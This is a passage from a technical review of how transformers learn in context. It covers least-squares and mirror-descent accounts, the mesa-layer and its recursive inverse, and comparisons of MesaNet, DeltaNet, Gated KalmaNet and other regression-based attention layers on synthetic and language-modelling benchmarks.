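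The lower threshold depended on which circuit formed first. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of previous-state attention without changing the architecture, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving the second MLP the identity of the current chain, the threshold rose tenfold. Near the threshold, among networks trained on the same kind of data with different random seeds, some formed an induction head and others never did. The upper threshold seems to depend on how many chains the network can store and retrieve. In a simplified model, removing one hidden layer from the MLP that retrieves chains lowered the upper threshold by a factor of ten.

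In these terms, K is infinite in the main experiments of von Oswald and colleagues and 1 in the shared-matrix experiment. The thresholds depend on the network and the task, so they could be very different from 94 and 7,000 for continuous linear systems. But a least-squares solver that appears with an unlimited number of matrices might not appear, or might not last, with a few hundred.

A transformer can also combine storing and estimating. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies sequences that all share one transition matrix π. To generate each new token, the process picks one of the last m tokens at random and uses π to draw the next token from it. The probabilities of picking each position, λ_1, ..., λ_m, are redrawn for every sequence. The best strategy is to store π in the weights and estimate the λ's from the context.

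The λ's are probabilities, so an ordinary gradient step could make them negative. Mirror descent avoids this by multiplying each λ by an exponential factor and rescaling them to sum to one. Starting from equal λ's, one step gives

λ_g ∝ exp(β γ̄_g),

where β sets the step size and γ̄_g is the average share of responsibility that position g bears for the tokens in the sequence. If the last token leads to the present one with probability 0.6 and the token before it with probability 0.2, for example, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25.

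This update is a softmax, so softmax attention suits it well. D'Angelo and Flammarion give exact weights for a three-layer transformer that performs one step of mirror descent. When they trained transformers from random weights, the predictions, attention patterns and learned transition matrix closely matched this construction. Deeper networks performed about as well as several steps. These results and those from von Oswald and colleagues' nonlinear task, where all sequences share f, suggest that training stores the constant parts of a problem in the weights and leaves the variable parts to be estimated in context, by a method that need not be least squares.

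### What theory says about training

Gradient descent may not find an algorithm that estimates well, even when unlimited variety makes estimation worthwhile. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved what training finds in a simple case. Their model is one layer of linear attention with tokens [0, s_t, s_{t−1}], and it divides the attention sum at position t by t − 1 to get an average. The sequences contain no noise, and W* is diagonal with complex entries of magnitude one, so each coordinate moves around its own circle, independently of the others.

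The analysis assumes gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) and convenient initial weights. The block that compares s_{i−1} with s_t starts as a multiple of the identity, aI, and the block that copies s_i into the prediction starts as another multiple, bI. The other relevant blocks start at zero.

The result then depends on the distribution of the first observation. Zheng and colleagues require that products of up to four different coordinates average to zero whenever at least one of them appears to the first power. They also require certain higher moments to be finite and the same for every coordinate. Independent, identically distributed coordinates with mean zero and finite moments meet these requirements. Under these conditions, the gradients of all the other weights stay at zero, and only a and b change. The training problem in a and b is not convex, but gradient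 flow always reaches its minimum. The product ab at that minimum is the same for all starting values, although a and b individually vary. The trained layer performs one step of gradient descent on the least-squares problem, starting from Φ = 0, with step size ab/(t − 1).

So training does find the algorithm in Proposition 1, but the algorithm often predicts badly. If the first observation is Gaussian, the prediction is on average only a fifth of the correct value, even with unlimited context. To see why, take a coordinate that moves around a circle of radius r. After a long context, the layer predicts abr² times the correct value, so the squared error is r²(1 − abr²)². On average over all sequences, this is smallest when

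ab = E[r⁴] / E[r⁶],

where E denotes the average. For a Gaussian with variance 1 this is 3/15, or one fifth. The layer then predicts a fifth of the correct value for a coordinate with r = 1, gets r = √5 exactly right, and predicts 1.8 times the correct value for r = 3. Rare large coordinates would cause enormous errors with a larger step, so training settles on one that is too small for most sequences.

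As in the contracting systems of Cole and colleagues, no fixed step size suits every sequence. This happens here because the first observation determines the size of all later ones, and more context does not change that.

Zheng and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for the trained layer to predict correctly in the long run. In effect, all nonzero coordinates must start at the same distance from zero. One case that meets the condition is a first observation with a single nonzero entry of c or −c, for which the right value of ab is 1/c². Gaussian and most other common distributions fail it. Simulations with five-dimensional sequences of length 100 confirmed both the factor of one fifth and the success of the sparse example. When the weights started at random values instead, the main blocks stayed diagonal but their entries differed, which is equivalent to gradient descent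 with a separate step size for each coordinate. The test errors were the same.

*How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* studies nearly the same model, but every sequence starts from a vector of ones and the attention sum is not divided by the number of terms. It proves that the training loss is smallest when the layer performs one gradient step from zero, with a step size of about 3/(2T) for sequences of maximum length T. The sum grows with the context while the step size stays fixed, so in long sequences the prediction is about half the correct size after a third of the sequence, the correct size after two thirds, and 1.5 times the correct size at the end.

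That theorem requires every block of the weights to remain a multiple of the identity. Zheng and colleagues show that, when the first observation is all ones, gradient flow produces a layer that performs plain gradient descent if the off-diagonal weights are held fixed, but not if they can change. In simulations, the two main blocks became dense matrices with strong diagonals, which suggests some form of preconditioned gradient descent. Zheng and colleagues describe this negative result as general, but they prove it only for this first observation.

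In *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025), each example in a prompt is a short sequence of zeros and ones from a Markov chain, and a linear attention layer has to predict the last state of a new sequence from the same chain. For sequences of two states, the paper derives the best weights exactly, and they are also denser than the best weights for regression with independent inputs. For longer sequences, it describes the best predictor in an enlarged space of parameters, but finding attention weights that implement this predictor is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method always works. Training may still find good approximations. The paper also shows that a particular family of multi-layer linear networks performs preconditioned gradient descent on a squared error combined with several linear objectives,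 but it does not show that training finds such weights.

The theorems on W* don't prove most of the empirical claims. They apply to a single layer of linear attention with already bound tokens, no noise, and matrices that commute with one another, which random orthogonal matrices generally do not. Neither paper proves that a deeper network trained on sequences learns the algorithm in Proposition 2.

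### Regression prompts after sequence training

A different test leaves training alone and changes the prompts. Von Oswald and colleagues took standard seven-layer transformers trained on linear dynamical systems and gave them regression problems. They drew a random orthogonal W* and independent Gaussian inputs x_i, computed y_i = W*x_i, and presented the sequence

x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, ..., x_N, y_N.

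They measured the error only when the network had to predict a y. The networks had never seen such sequences, because in training every observation followed from the one before, but here x_2 is unrelated to y_1.

The least-squares account predicts a specific mistake. A network that binds every pair of neighbours collects the n correct pairs (x_i, y_i), but also n − 1 false pairs (y_i, x_{i+1}). For example, suppose in one dimension that the true rule is y = x and the prompt so far is 1, 1, −2. The correct pair (1, 1) gives a coefficient of 1, the false pair (1, −2) gives −2, and the least-squares fit to both is −0.5. The network would then predict 1 where the answer is −2, which is a larger error than predicting zero.

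False targets act like heavy noise, which hurts a weakly regularized fit most when there are about as many pairs as dimensions. In ten dimensions, that happens after about five examples. The error should therefore rise at first, then fall as the false targets average out. Some error remains even with many examples, because the false pairs still add their inputs to A_t. True and false inputs then contribute equally, so A_t is twice as large as it should be and the fitted matrix approaches W*/2. The remaining squared error is a quarter of the error from always predicting zero.

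The trained transformers' error rose temporarily, then fell towards a suboptimal level. Von Oswald and colleagues ran ordinary least squares on the same pairs, true and false, and found a similar error curve with the same early rise. Two-layer hybrid softmax-mesa models, whose second layer solves least squares by design, behaved similarly.

This is some of the better evidence for the account, because the prompts differ from the training data and the account explains the errors as well as the successes. It supports the use of bound pairs more strongly than it supports least squares in particular, because a network that used kernel regression on the same pairs would also make errors whenever a query resembled an earlier y_i. The published comparison does not include kernel regression.

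A temporary rise in error also occurs in language models, where researchers call it early ascent. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that false pairs are one cause. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) offers another explanation. A few examples lead the model to retrieve a misleading task from its training, and it learns the actual task only after more examples. The paper proves that early ascent occurs if the misleading task gives a higher error than using no examples, and if the training tasks cluster tightly enough around a few typical ones. This explanation does not fit the transformers tested here, because their training matrices were spread evenly over all orthogonal matrices rather than clustered. Both causes could contribute to early ascent in language models.

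If false pairs are the problem, separating the examples should help. Von Oswald and colleagues inserted the same extra token after every y_i and tuned only that token's vector, for 5,000 steps. The error fell considerably, which makes sense because y_i is no longer followed by a random x_{i+1}. But the token creates new false pairs, with y_i as the input and the separator as the target, so exact least squares on all neighbouring pairs would still be biased towards W*/2. If the network did better than that with the tuned token, its nonlinear parts must have helped, perhaps by treating the separator differently from an ordinary observation.

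Adding a tuned prefix of 20 tokens to the prompt lowered the error further, mainly for the first few examples. For a least-squares solver, the prefix acts as extra observations that appear in every prompt. It adds a fixed matrix to A_t, much as a stronger penalty would, which matters most when there are few real examples. Both methods resemble prompt tuning and prefix tuning in language models, which also improve performance without changing the weights.

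In the last test, the prompt switched from one W* to another halfway through. The transformers could also learn the second task, despite never having trained on such a switch. Von Oswald and colleagues expected this from a least-squares solver, which keeps updating its fit as pairs arrive. But plain least squares would adapt slowly, because it weights old and new pairs equally. After many examples of the first task, its squared error on the second would start at about 1.25 times the error of always predicting zero. After equally many examples of the second task, it would still be about 0.63 times that baseline, compared with 0.25 times if the first task had never appeared.

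## What does the mesa-layer compute, and what does its success show?

Under Proposition 2, a stack of linear attention layers reaches the exact least-squares solution only in the limit of infinitely many layers. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore designed the mesa-layer, a single attention layer that computes the exact solution at every position. They also proposed it as a test of their account, arguing that if ordinary transformers spend many layers approximating least squares, building in an exact solver should improve performance.

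### Least squares as an attention layer

Like any attention layer, the mesa-layer computes a key k_i, a value v_i and a query q_t from the vectors it receives. It then finds the linear map that best turns the keys so far into their values,

Φ_t = argmin_Φ ½ Σ_{i≤t} ‖v_i − Φk_i‖² + (1/2λ)‖Φ‖²,

and outputs Φ_t q_t. The keys are the inputs of a regression problem, the values are its targets, and the query is the new input for which the layer makes a prediction. The solution in closed form is

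Φ_t = (Σ_{i≤t} v_i k_iᵀ) R_t, with R_t = (Σ_{i≤t} k_i k_iᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹.

If the tokens are bound, the layer can use s_{i−1} as the key, s_i as the value and s_t as the query. R_t then equals A_t⁻¹, and the output is the exact prediction Φ_t s_t. Training sets the projections that produce the keys, values and queries, as well as a separate λ for each head.

Linear attention is a limiting case. When λ is very small, I/λ dwarfs the sum over the keys and R_t is close to λI. The output is then close to

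λ Σ_{i≤t} v_i (k_iᵀq_t),

which is linear attention multiplied by λ. The factor makes the output vanish as λ goes to 0, but the output matrix that follows can undo the scaling. The same formula describes one gradient step from zero with step size λ. Changing λ therefore moves the layer between the single step of Proposition 1 and an almost unpenalized exact fit.

### Updating the inverse

Inverting a matrix from scratch at every position would be expensive. But each new pair adds only the term k_t k_tᵀ to the matrix, and the Sherman–Morrison formula turns the old inverse into the new one:

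R_t = R_{t−1} − (R_{t−1}k_t)(R_{t−1}k_t)ᵀ / (1 + k_tᵀR_{t−1}k_t), with R_0 = λI.

The mesa-layer uses recursive least squares, a method that goes back to Gauss. It requires two more vector-matrix and two more vector-vector multiplications per position than standard self-attention.

Take λ = 1, keys 1 and 2, and values 0.5 and 1, so that the true slope is 0.5. The recursion gives

R_0 = 1

R_1 = 1 − 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2

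R_2 = 1/2 − 1/(1 + 2) = 1/6.

The sum of the products of values and keys is 0.5 · 1 + 1 · 2 = 2.5, so the fitted slope is 2.5/6 = 0.417. Without the penalty, the slope would be 2.5/5 = 0.5, which fits both pairs exactly. With the penalty, adding a third pair with key 3 and value 1.5 would raise the slope to 7/15 = 0.467.

Linear attention uses the sum itself, 2.5, as its slope. After the first two pairs, for a query of 3, linear attention outputs 7.5 and the mesa-layer outputs 1.25, while the correct answer is 1.5. A trained linear layer could multiply its output by 0.2 to get this sequence right, but that factor would be wrong for sequences of a different scale.

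When the layer generates predictions one at a time, it carries forward only two matrices, the sum of value-key products and R_t. Their size does not depend on the length of the sequence, so the layer's memory use stays constant, as in linear attention.

### Training through the layer

Training the network also requires the gradient of the loss with respect to every key, and each key affects all later R_t. Standard automatic differentiation software would store R_t at every position. Von Oswald and colleagues' small language models used 12 heads, 64-dimensional keys and 1,024 positions, so storing every R_t would take about 50 million numbers per layer and sequence, 64 times as many as the keys.

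They avoid this by running the Sherman–Morrison formula in reverse. They keep only the last inverse and the layer's inputs, and then remove one key at a time:

R_{t−1} = R_t + (R_tk_t)(R_tk_t)ᵀ / (1 − k_tᵀR_tk_t).

In the example, removing the key 2 from R_2 = 1/6 gives 1/6 + (1/9)/(1/3) = 1/2, and removing the key 1 then gives 1, which is the correct R_0. As it moves backward through the sequence, the algorithm also accumulates the derivative of the loss with respect to R_t. Since R_0 = λI, the gradient for λ is the sum of the diagonal entries of the derivative with respect to R_0.

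The reverse pass saves memory but not time. R_t depends on R_{t−1}, so the layer must process the sequence one position at a time, forwards and then backwards. This makes training slow on modern chips, which get their speed from parallel computation. Linear attention also keeps a running sum, but a processor can compute parts of that sum simultaneously and then add them. The mesa-layer could sum its key products in the same way, but it would then need a separate matrix inversion at every position.

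Von Oswald and colleagues describe one way around the problem in an appendix. It approximates R_t q_t with a truncated Neumann series, by applying a slightly modified linear attention layer several times with the same weights. This runs in parallel over positions but is no longer exact, and it amounts to the iteration of Proposition 2 inside one layer. (MesaNet, the later parallel version, uses a faster solver.)

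The appendix also gives a version with forgetting, in which a factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of all earlier pairs at each step. This could help when a prompt switches from one W* to another, because plain least squares adapts slowly. However, the recursion reduces the penalty at the same rate, so with γ = 0.9 only about 0.5% of it remains after 50 positions. In the MesaNet paper, von Oswald and colleagues report that forgetting makes the recursion numerically unstable.

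### Intention and DeltaNet

A few months before the mesa-layer, *Exploring the Space of Key-Value-Query Models with Intention* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2023) had already proposed a layer called intention, which applies the same regularized least-squares fit to keys, values and queries. Intention has no causal mask, so a single fit to all the keys and values serves every query, without recursion. This suits problems in which the examples and the queries arrive as separate sets. The mesa-layer adapts the idea to sequences, where each position needs its own fit.

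Garnelo and Czarnecki proved that transformers built from softmax attention cannot represent the least-squares solution exactly. They also estimated that a transformer performing one gradient step per layer would need about 24 layers to approximate the solution for a problem with 1,000 dimensions and a condition number of 10, assuming an optimal step size.

The other close relative is DeltaNet, which Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, introduced to fix a weakness of linear attention. Linear attention only ever adds to its fast weights. Once a sequence has more pairs than the keys have dimensions, the keys can no longer all be orthogonal and the stored values interfere with one another. DeltaNet instead corrects what it has stored:

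Φ_t = Φ_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − Φ_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀ.

The bracketed term is the difference between the new value and the value that the fast weights currently return for that key. The network computes β_t, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) identifies the formula with the delta rule, a learning rule from 1960, with k_t as the input, v_t as the target and β_t as the learning rate. The update is one gradient step on the squared error of the latest key-value pair.

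Recursive least squares can take almost the same form:

Φ_t = Φ_{t−1} + (v_t − Φ_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀR_t.

The only change is that the matrix R_t replaces the number β_t. The earlier problem shows the difference. Its true weights are (1, 1), and its examples are x = (1, 0), y = 1 and x = (1, 1), y = 2. If β_t is chosen so that each update fits the new example exactly, DeltaNet performs the single pass of online gradient descent from the earlier discussion of causal stacks. It moves to (1, 0) and then to (1.5, 0.5), which no longer fits the first example. A mesa-layer with λ = 100 moves to (0.99, 0) and then to (1.00, 0.99), because R_t puts almost all of the second correction into the second coordinate, which the first example gave no information about.

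| Layer | Loss | Update at each position | Weights after both examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | −v_tᵀΦk_t, for the latest pair | one gradient step | (3, 2) |
| DeltaNet | squared error on the latest pair | one gradient step | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Mesa-layer | squared error on all pairs, plus a penalty | exact minimum | (1.00, 0.99) |

DeltaNet needs less compute and memory because it has no second matrix, and it can approach the right answer if similar pairs keep arriving. The mesa-layer's advantage is greatest when the context is short or the keys are strongly correlated.

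### Results on the synthetic tasks

Von Oswald and colleagues first tested the layer on the fully observed task with tokens that were already bound. A single mesa-layer had a far lower loss than a single linear attention layer. Six linear attention layers came close to matching the mesa-layer. The mesa-layer also beat every other model they tried on the contracting systems.

Ordinary tokens contain one observation each, so an earlier layer has to bind the observations together before the mesa-layer processes them. The hybrid softmax-mesa model therefore has a softmax attention layer followed by a mesa-layer, an arrangement taken directly from the theory.

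Von Oswald and colleagues compared this two-layer hybrid with standard transformers that had seven softmax attention layers. The hybrid had the lowest error on all three task families (fully observed, partially observed and nonlinear). Before its only exact solve, it has to gather several observations in the partially observed tasks and compute nonlinear features in the nonlinear ones. One softmax layer and the MLP that follows it were evidently enough for this preparation.

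Replacing the softmax layer as well worsened performance, which is consistent with the weaker token binding in models with two mesa-layers. A mesa-layer is probably bad at copying. To copy the previous observation, it would have to fit a linear map from positional codes to observations. The context had 50 observations, but the codes had 40 dimensions, so even without a penalty the map could reproduce at most 40 unrelated observations exactly, a limit that a softmax head does not have.

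### Does the hybrid's success tell us about ordinary transformers?

The hybrid should outperform standard transformers whether or not von Oswald and colleagues are right about how those transformers work, although they treat its performance as additional evidence for their theory. They chose tasks that least squares solves well and then built a least-squares solver into the network. An exact solver will beat ordinary transformers if they approximate least squares, and it will also beat them, probably by more, if they do something less suitable, such as retrieving similar observations.

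The experiments of Garnelo and Czarnecki show that such a layer can owe much of its success to its design. In one experiment, networks had to reconstruct a sine curve from a few points. Given enough points, an intention network with random, untrained weights matched its trained competitors. They remark that this is unsurprising, because the layer performs linear regression as part of its computation. The advantage disappeared on a task that looks less like regression, finding the odd one out among ten images. A four-layer network with intention layers reached 95.1% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for softmax attention and 94.4% for linear attention.

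The comparison could still have gone against the theory if a seven-layer transformer had exploited the orthogonality of W*, which least squares ignores, and so needed less context than the hybrid. The hybrid's lower error is evidence that the transformers did not exploit orthogonality, or at least not well enough to beat the hybrid. It also shows that binding followed by one exact solve is sufficient for these tasks, though a seven-layer network may still solve them differently.

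Von Oswald and colleagues also make a better argument, based on ordinary transformers. As these transformers get deeper, their loss approaches that of the hybrid, as one would expect if each extra layer brought them closer to the least-squares solution. Softmax kernel regression had a higher error than least squares at every dimension tested, so it should level off sooner.

Even so, the hybrid's loss is probably close to the best that any model can achieve on these tasks, and any kind of network that improves with depth will approach that loss. How fast the loss falls with depth is therefore more informative than its final value. The earlier comparison is stronger in this respect, because three-layer and seven-layer transformers had nearly the same error curves as three and seven steps of Proposition 2.

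Shared errors are also stronger evidence of a shared method than shared successes are. On regression prompts, the hybrid and the ordinary transformer made similar errors, and the hybrid's must have come from a least-squares fit to the false pairs. This suggests that the ordinary transformer computes a similar fit, though it could instead be doing kernel regression on the same pairs.

The hybrids were separate networks trained from scratch. A more direct substitution test would start from a trained transformer, freeze its first layer, replace the other six with a mesa-layer and train only the new part. If this worked, the first layer's output would have to contain a regression problem in a usable form. Matching predictions from the original and modified networks on individual sequences would then be stronger evidence than similar average losses.

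Discussing their small language models, von Oswald and colleagues concede that good results from hybrid models are "not sufficient" to establish mesa-optimization in standard transformers. They still take the results as a hint that it might occur there.

A built-in solver does not determine what a network learns. When all training sequences shared a single W*, a trained mesa-layer learned W* during training, as the linear attention networks did. If it stores W* in the value projection, the layer fits a map from each s_i to W*s_i, including the current observation. With λ = 1 and ten-dimensional observations, the first prediction would then typically have about 91% of the correct size. The layer would still solve a least-squares problem exactly, but the answer would already be in the weights. In the MesaNet paper, von Oswald and colleagues likewise distinguish the objectives that the layer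 minimizes, which training discovers, from the optimizer, which it does not.

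## Does the mesa-layer work in language models?

Least squares suits the synthetic tasks because of how researchers generated the sequences. In text, the next word is not a linear function of the previous one, but a mesa-layer does not need it to be. The layer fits a linear map from keys to values, and the model can learn keys and values that make this map useful for prediction.

Von Oswald and colleagues tested the mesa-layer in small language models trained on the Pile. Each model began with a softmax layer that can copy neighbouring tokens, and the later layers differed. With both two and four attention layers, the mesa-layer models had a lower loss than the linear-attention models and matched or approached models that used softmax throughout. The advantage over linear attention suggests that the exact solution helps with real text, though it is not surprising, because training could always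 reduce the mesa-layer to linear attention by making λ very small.

### From the mesa-layer to MesaNet

The original layer did not scale well. When von Oswald and colleagues tried it in a 400-million-parameter language model, training took about ten times as long as with newer layers, and perplexity was about 3.2 points (23%) higher. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model guessing uniformly among 11 tokens would have a perplexity of 11. They blame the higher perplexity on the layer's lack of forget gates, which its recursion could not handle stably.

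MesaNet, which they released in June 2025 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, addresses both problems. Each head carries two running matrices:

B_t = γ_t B_{t−1} + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

K_t = γ_t K_{t−1} + β_t k_t k_tᵀ,

and its output is B_t (K_t + Λ)⁻¹ q_t. The forget gate γ_t and the input gate β_t are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current token. The pair at position i therefore counts in the squared error with weight β_i γ_{i+1} ⋯ γ_t. The network can give an unimportant token little weight from the start, or discard most of the past when the topic changes. Λ is a diagonal matrix of trained penalties that replaces I/λ. The layer adds it only when it solves the problem, so forgetting no longer erodes the penalty, as it did in the recursion.

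The layer also no longer carries an inverse from one position to the next. For each query, it solves (K_t + Λ)x = q_t with the conjugate gradient method. Like the Richardson iteration in Proposition 2, this method improves x using only matrix-vector products. But it calculates its step sizes and directions from the problem itself, so it needs no coefficients chosen in advance. In exact arithmetic, it reaches the solution in at most as many steps as x has dimensions. For a two-dimensional problem with eigenvalues 1 and 10, it needs two steps, whereas two Richardson steps with the best fixed step size can leave 67% of the initial error. MesaNet's keys have 128 dimensions, and the main experiments use 30 steps.

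These products make parallel training possible. The layer divides the sequence into chunks and stores K only at the chunk boundaries. For a position t in the chunk that starts after position c, the product with a vector p is

K_t p = w_{t,c} K_c p + Σ_{i=c+1}^{t} w_{t,i} k_i (k_iᵀp),

where the numbers w combine the gates. The sum is linear attention with k_i as both key and value, the same operation that Proposition 2 uses. Fast software for it already existed, and it handles all positions in a chunk at once. Each solver step still has to wait for the previous step, but no position has to wait for the solution at an earlier position.

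### Results at one billion parameters

Von Oswald and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a large text collection, using sequences of 2,048 tokens. All models had the same overall architecture and were trained on the same data in the same order. They differed only in the layer that moves information between positions and in the learning rate, which was tuned for each model. The comparison included Mamba2, a form of linear attention with forgetting; Gated DeltaNet, which adds forgetting to DeltaNet; Hawk, a recurrent model whose memory is a vector instead of a matrix; and a transformer whose attention reached back only 1,024 tokens.

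| Model | Perplexity, Lambada (short passages) | Perplexity, Qasper (long papers) | Global reasoning, % | Recall, % | Word scrambling, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 26.67 | 14.89 | 41.2 | 25.0 | 6.5 |
| Mamba2 | 28.02 | 14.02 | 41.6 | 37.7 | 4.2 |
| DeltaNet | 27.08 | 13.44 | 43.9 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 26.79 | 13.28 | 44.8 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
| MesaNet | 26.78 | 13.13 | 45.0 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
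| Transformer, 1,024-token window | 27.22 | 13.11 | 45.7 | 40.8 | 6.7 |
| Transformer | 27.16 | 12.86 | 45.5 | 52.3 | 7.0 |

MesaNet had the lowest average perplexity over six text collections among the models with a single type of recurrent layer, but the margin was small. It averaged 13.79, compared with 13.87 for Gated DeltaNet and 14.05 for DeltaNet. On held-out SlimPajama text, MesaNet reached 10.83 and Gated DeltaNet 10.89. Gated DeltaNet takes a single gradient step on the latest pair, so most of the benefit does not require an exact solution over the whole context.

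MesaNet also matched the full transformer's perplexity on average, but the two models did well at different positions in the sequence. Most of the recurrent models predicted better than the transformer over roughly the first 64 tokens and worse later on, while MesaNet kept its lead until after token 512. The table shows the same pattern between Lambada, whose passages average only 78 tokens, and Qasper, which consists of long papers.

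Hawk was the best of these models over the first 64 tokens, and it solves no regression problem. So although least squares makes good use of a few examples, it probably doesn't explain the early lead. The exact solution is a more plausible reason for MesaNet's longer lead. Von Oswald and colleagues also built a model that alternates Hawk layers with mesa-layers, and its average perplexity was lower than the transformer's.

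To help interpret the benchmarks, the researchers also trained transformers with very short attention windows. With a window of four tokens, a transformer scored 49.6% on a group of common-sense tests, compared with 51.6% for the full transformer. These tests evidently require little context, so MesaNet's 50.5% on them is weak evidence about its memory. The "global reasoning" tests in the table are those on which a longer window clearly helped. On those tests, MesaNet scored slightly higher than the other recurrent models and slightly lower than the transformer.

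MesaNet trails the transformer most in recall, where a model has to find information in the text it has just read. It scored 41.8%, compared with 52.3% for the transformer. The gap was about the same at the larger size of 400 million parameters, where the scores were 39.3% and 50.0%. A softmax layer keeps every key and value, while a mesa-layer compresses them into two fixed-size matrices. With 128-dimensional keys, even the best linear map cannot in general reproduce the values of more than 128 key-value pairs exactly.

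### What the solver costs, and what the heads do

With k solver steps, the mesa-layer takes roughly k times as many arithmetic operations as simple forms of linear attention such as Mamba2. Softmax attention takes more operations per token as the text grows, so the mesa-layer eventually takes fewer. Counting only the largest terms for one head with n-dimensional keys, softmax attention takes about 2tn multiplications at position t, and the solver takes about kn². With n = 128 and k = 30, the two are equal near position 1,900.

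The difference in running time is smaller than these counts suggest. MesaNet's training throughput on an Nvidia H100 was competitive with the other models'. When a model generates text one token at a time, moving data in and out of memory takes longer than the arithmetic, and MesaNet's speed was again similar to that of other linear models. The second matrix adds less than 1% to the total memory for parameters and state.

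Many of the 30 steps are also unnecessary. When von Oswald and colleagues let the solver in a trained model stop once its error fell below a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the model performed as well as before with about nine steps on average. Reducing the steps equally everywhere worked less well and mainly hurt predictions late in the text.

This is because the heads in almost every layer fall into two groups. In one or two heads per layer, the condition number of K_t + Λ is large and grows with the length of the text, while in the others it stays fairly low throughout. The heads with a large condition number need many steps. They often have a forget gate close to 1 whatever the input, so they fit nearly the whole text with almost equal weights.

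Forgetting keeps the problem easy by limiting its condition number. Suppose all keys have length 1, every penalty is 0.25, and γ is always 0.9. The weights of all past pairs then add up to at most 10, so no eigenvalue of K_t can exceed 10, and the condition number is at most 10.25/0.25 = 41. Without forgetting, the weights can add up to 2,048 by the end of a training sequence, and the bound rises to about 8,200.

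The heads that barely forget come closest to the original mesa-objective, a fit to the entire context. Training produced a few of them in almost every layer, though it could have made every head forget quickly. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest using the old recursion for these heads when the model generates text, because forgetting makes that recursion unstable.

### A family of regression layers

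MesaNet is one of several recent layers whose designers started from a regression problem over the context. Von Oswald and colleagues compare these layers by the loss each one reduces.

| Layer | Pairs in the loss | Method |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | the latest | one gradient step |
| Longhorn | the latest, plus a penalty for changing the previous fit | exact minimum, simplified in practice |
| Titans | a recent batch | gradient steps with momentum |
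| Atlas | a sliding window | steps of Muon, which they class as a second-order optimizer |
| MesaNet | all, with gated weights | conjugate gradient |

Longhorn computes an exact minimum at each step. For a key k and weight β, its update leaves 1/(1 + β‖k‖²) of the error on the latest pair. With β = 1 and a key of length 2, one fifth of the error remains, while a DeltaNet step with the same β would overshoot and triple it. The minimization thus sets a safe step size automatically, but like DeltaNet, Longhorn never returns to earlier pairs. Atlas revisits earlier pairs within its window, and it can also fit a small neural network instead of a linear map.

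The closest relative of MesaNet is the layer that Peng, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Gated KalmaNet*. It minimizes the same kind of gated, regularized squared error but solves the problem with the Chebyshev method, the accelerated iteration that von Oswald and colleagues used as a benchmark for trained transformers. That method needs to know the range of the eigenvalues in advance. Peng and colleagues guarantee a range by making the penalty proportional to the size of K_t:

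λ_t = 0.02 ‖K_t‖,

where ‖K_t‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and λ_t is the penalty strength (1/λ in the earlier notation). No eigenvalue of K_t exceeds ‖K_t‖, so the condition number is at most 1.02/0.02 = 51. The price is that the penalty never becomes negligible, however long the text. Along any direction whose eigenvalue is below 2% of ‖K_t‖, the fit shrinks to less than half of the unpenalized solution.

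Peng and colleagues criticize MesaNet for lacking such a bound. They note that its condition numbers reach about 500. In the 16-bit format common in training, numbers have a relative precision of about 0.007, so in the worst case the error is 3.5 times the size of the answer. They could not train the public implementation without numerical failures. In a five-layer test network, the gradients from the conjugate gradient method differed from the exact ones by almost 100%, compared with about 0.0001% for Chebyshev. Von Oswald and colleagues did train MesaNets with up to a billion parameters and describe the layer as stable, so the problem probably depends on the implementation and numerical precision.

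Peng and colleagues trained models with 2.8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Gated KalmaNet averaged 58.9% over ten tests, ahead of Gated DeltaNet at 57.0% and behind a transformer at 63.9%. The transformer's lead came entirely from recall. Gated KalmaNet averaged 65.6% on the eight common-sense tests, above the transformer's 63.5%, but it scored only 12.9% on FDA, a test that requires copying facts out of documents, where the transformer scored 58.5%.

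A version of Gated KalmaNet trained without forgetting averaged only 50.5%. This is below Gated DeltaNet and slightly below plain DeltaNet (51.3%), although neither of those models solves a least-squares problem over the whole context. The original mesa-layer's unweighted fit to everything in the context therefore seems to be a poor objective for text. Adding forgetting to Gated KalmaNet raised the average by 8.4 points, while switching from Gated DeltaNet to Gated KalmaNet raised it by 1.9.

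Gated KalmaNet did badly on one long-context test, in which the fact to be retrieved appears once and 95% of the words in the prompt can be filler that repeats more than 10,000 times. The layer's regression minimizes squared error over the whole context, so it gives most weight to the filler, which contributes most of the pairs. When this test is excluded, the layer was competitive with other recurrent layers on synthetic recall.

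### Cheaper approximations and larger models

Several designs from 2026 keep only part of the least-squares solution. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (Tumma, Loo and Rus, 2026) starts from recursive least squares, which is DeltaNet with a full matrix in place of its step size. It replaces this matrix with a diagonal one based on a running sum of the squared key entries, so each coordinate gets its own step size. For stability, it also restricts the corrections to a narrow range, such as 2/3 to 3/2, which makes the method quite different from exact least squares.

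In models with one billion parameters, even this mild correction raised Gated DeltaNet's average on common-sense tests from 55.4% to 56.4% and its recall from 33.9% to 35.0%. Training a 340-million-parameter version was more than 20% faster than training MesaNet. *OSDN* (2026) also adds a diagonal preconditioner to DeltaNet but learns it while processing the sequence.

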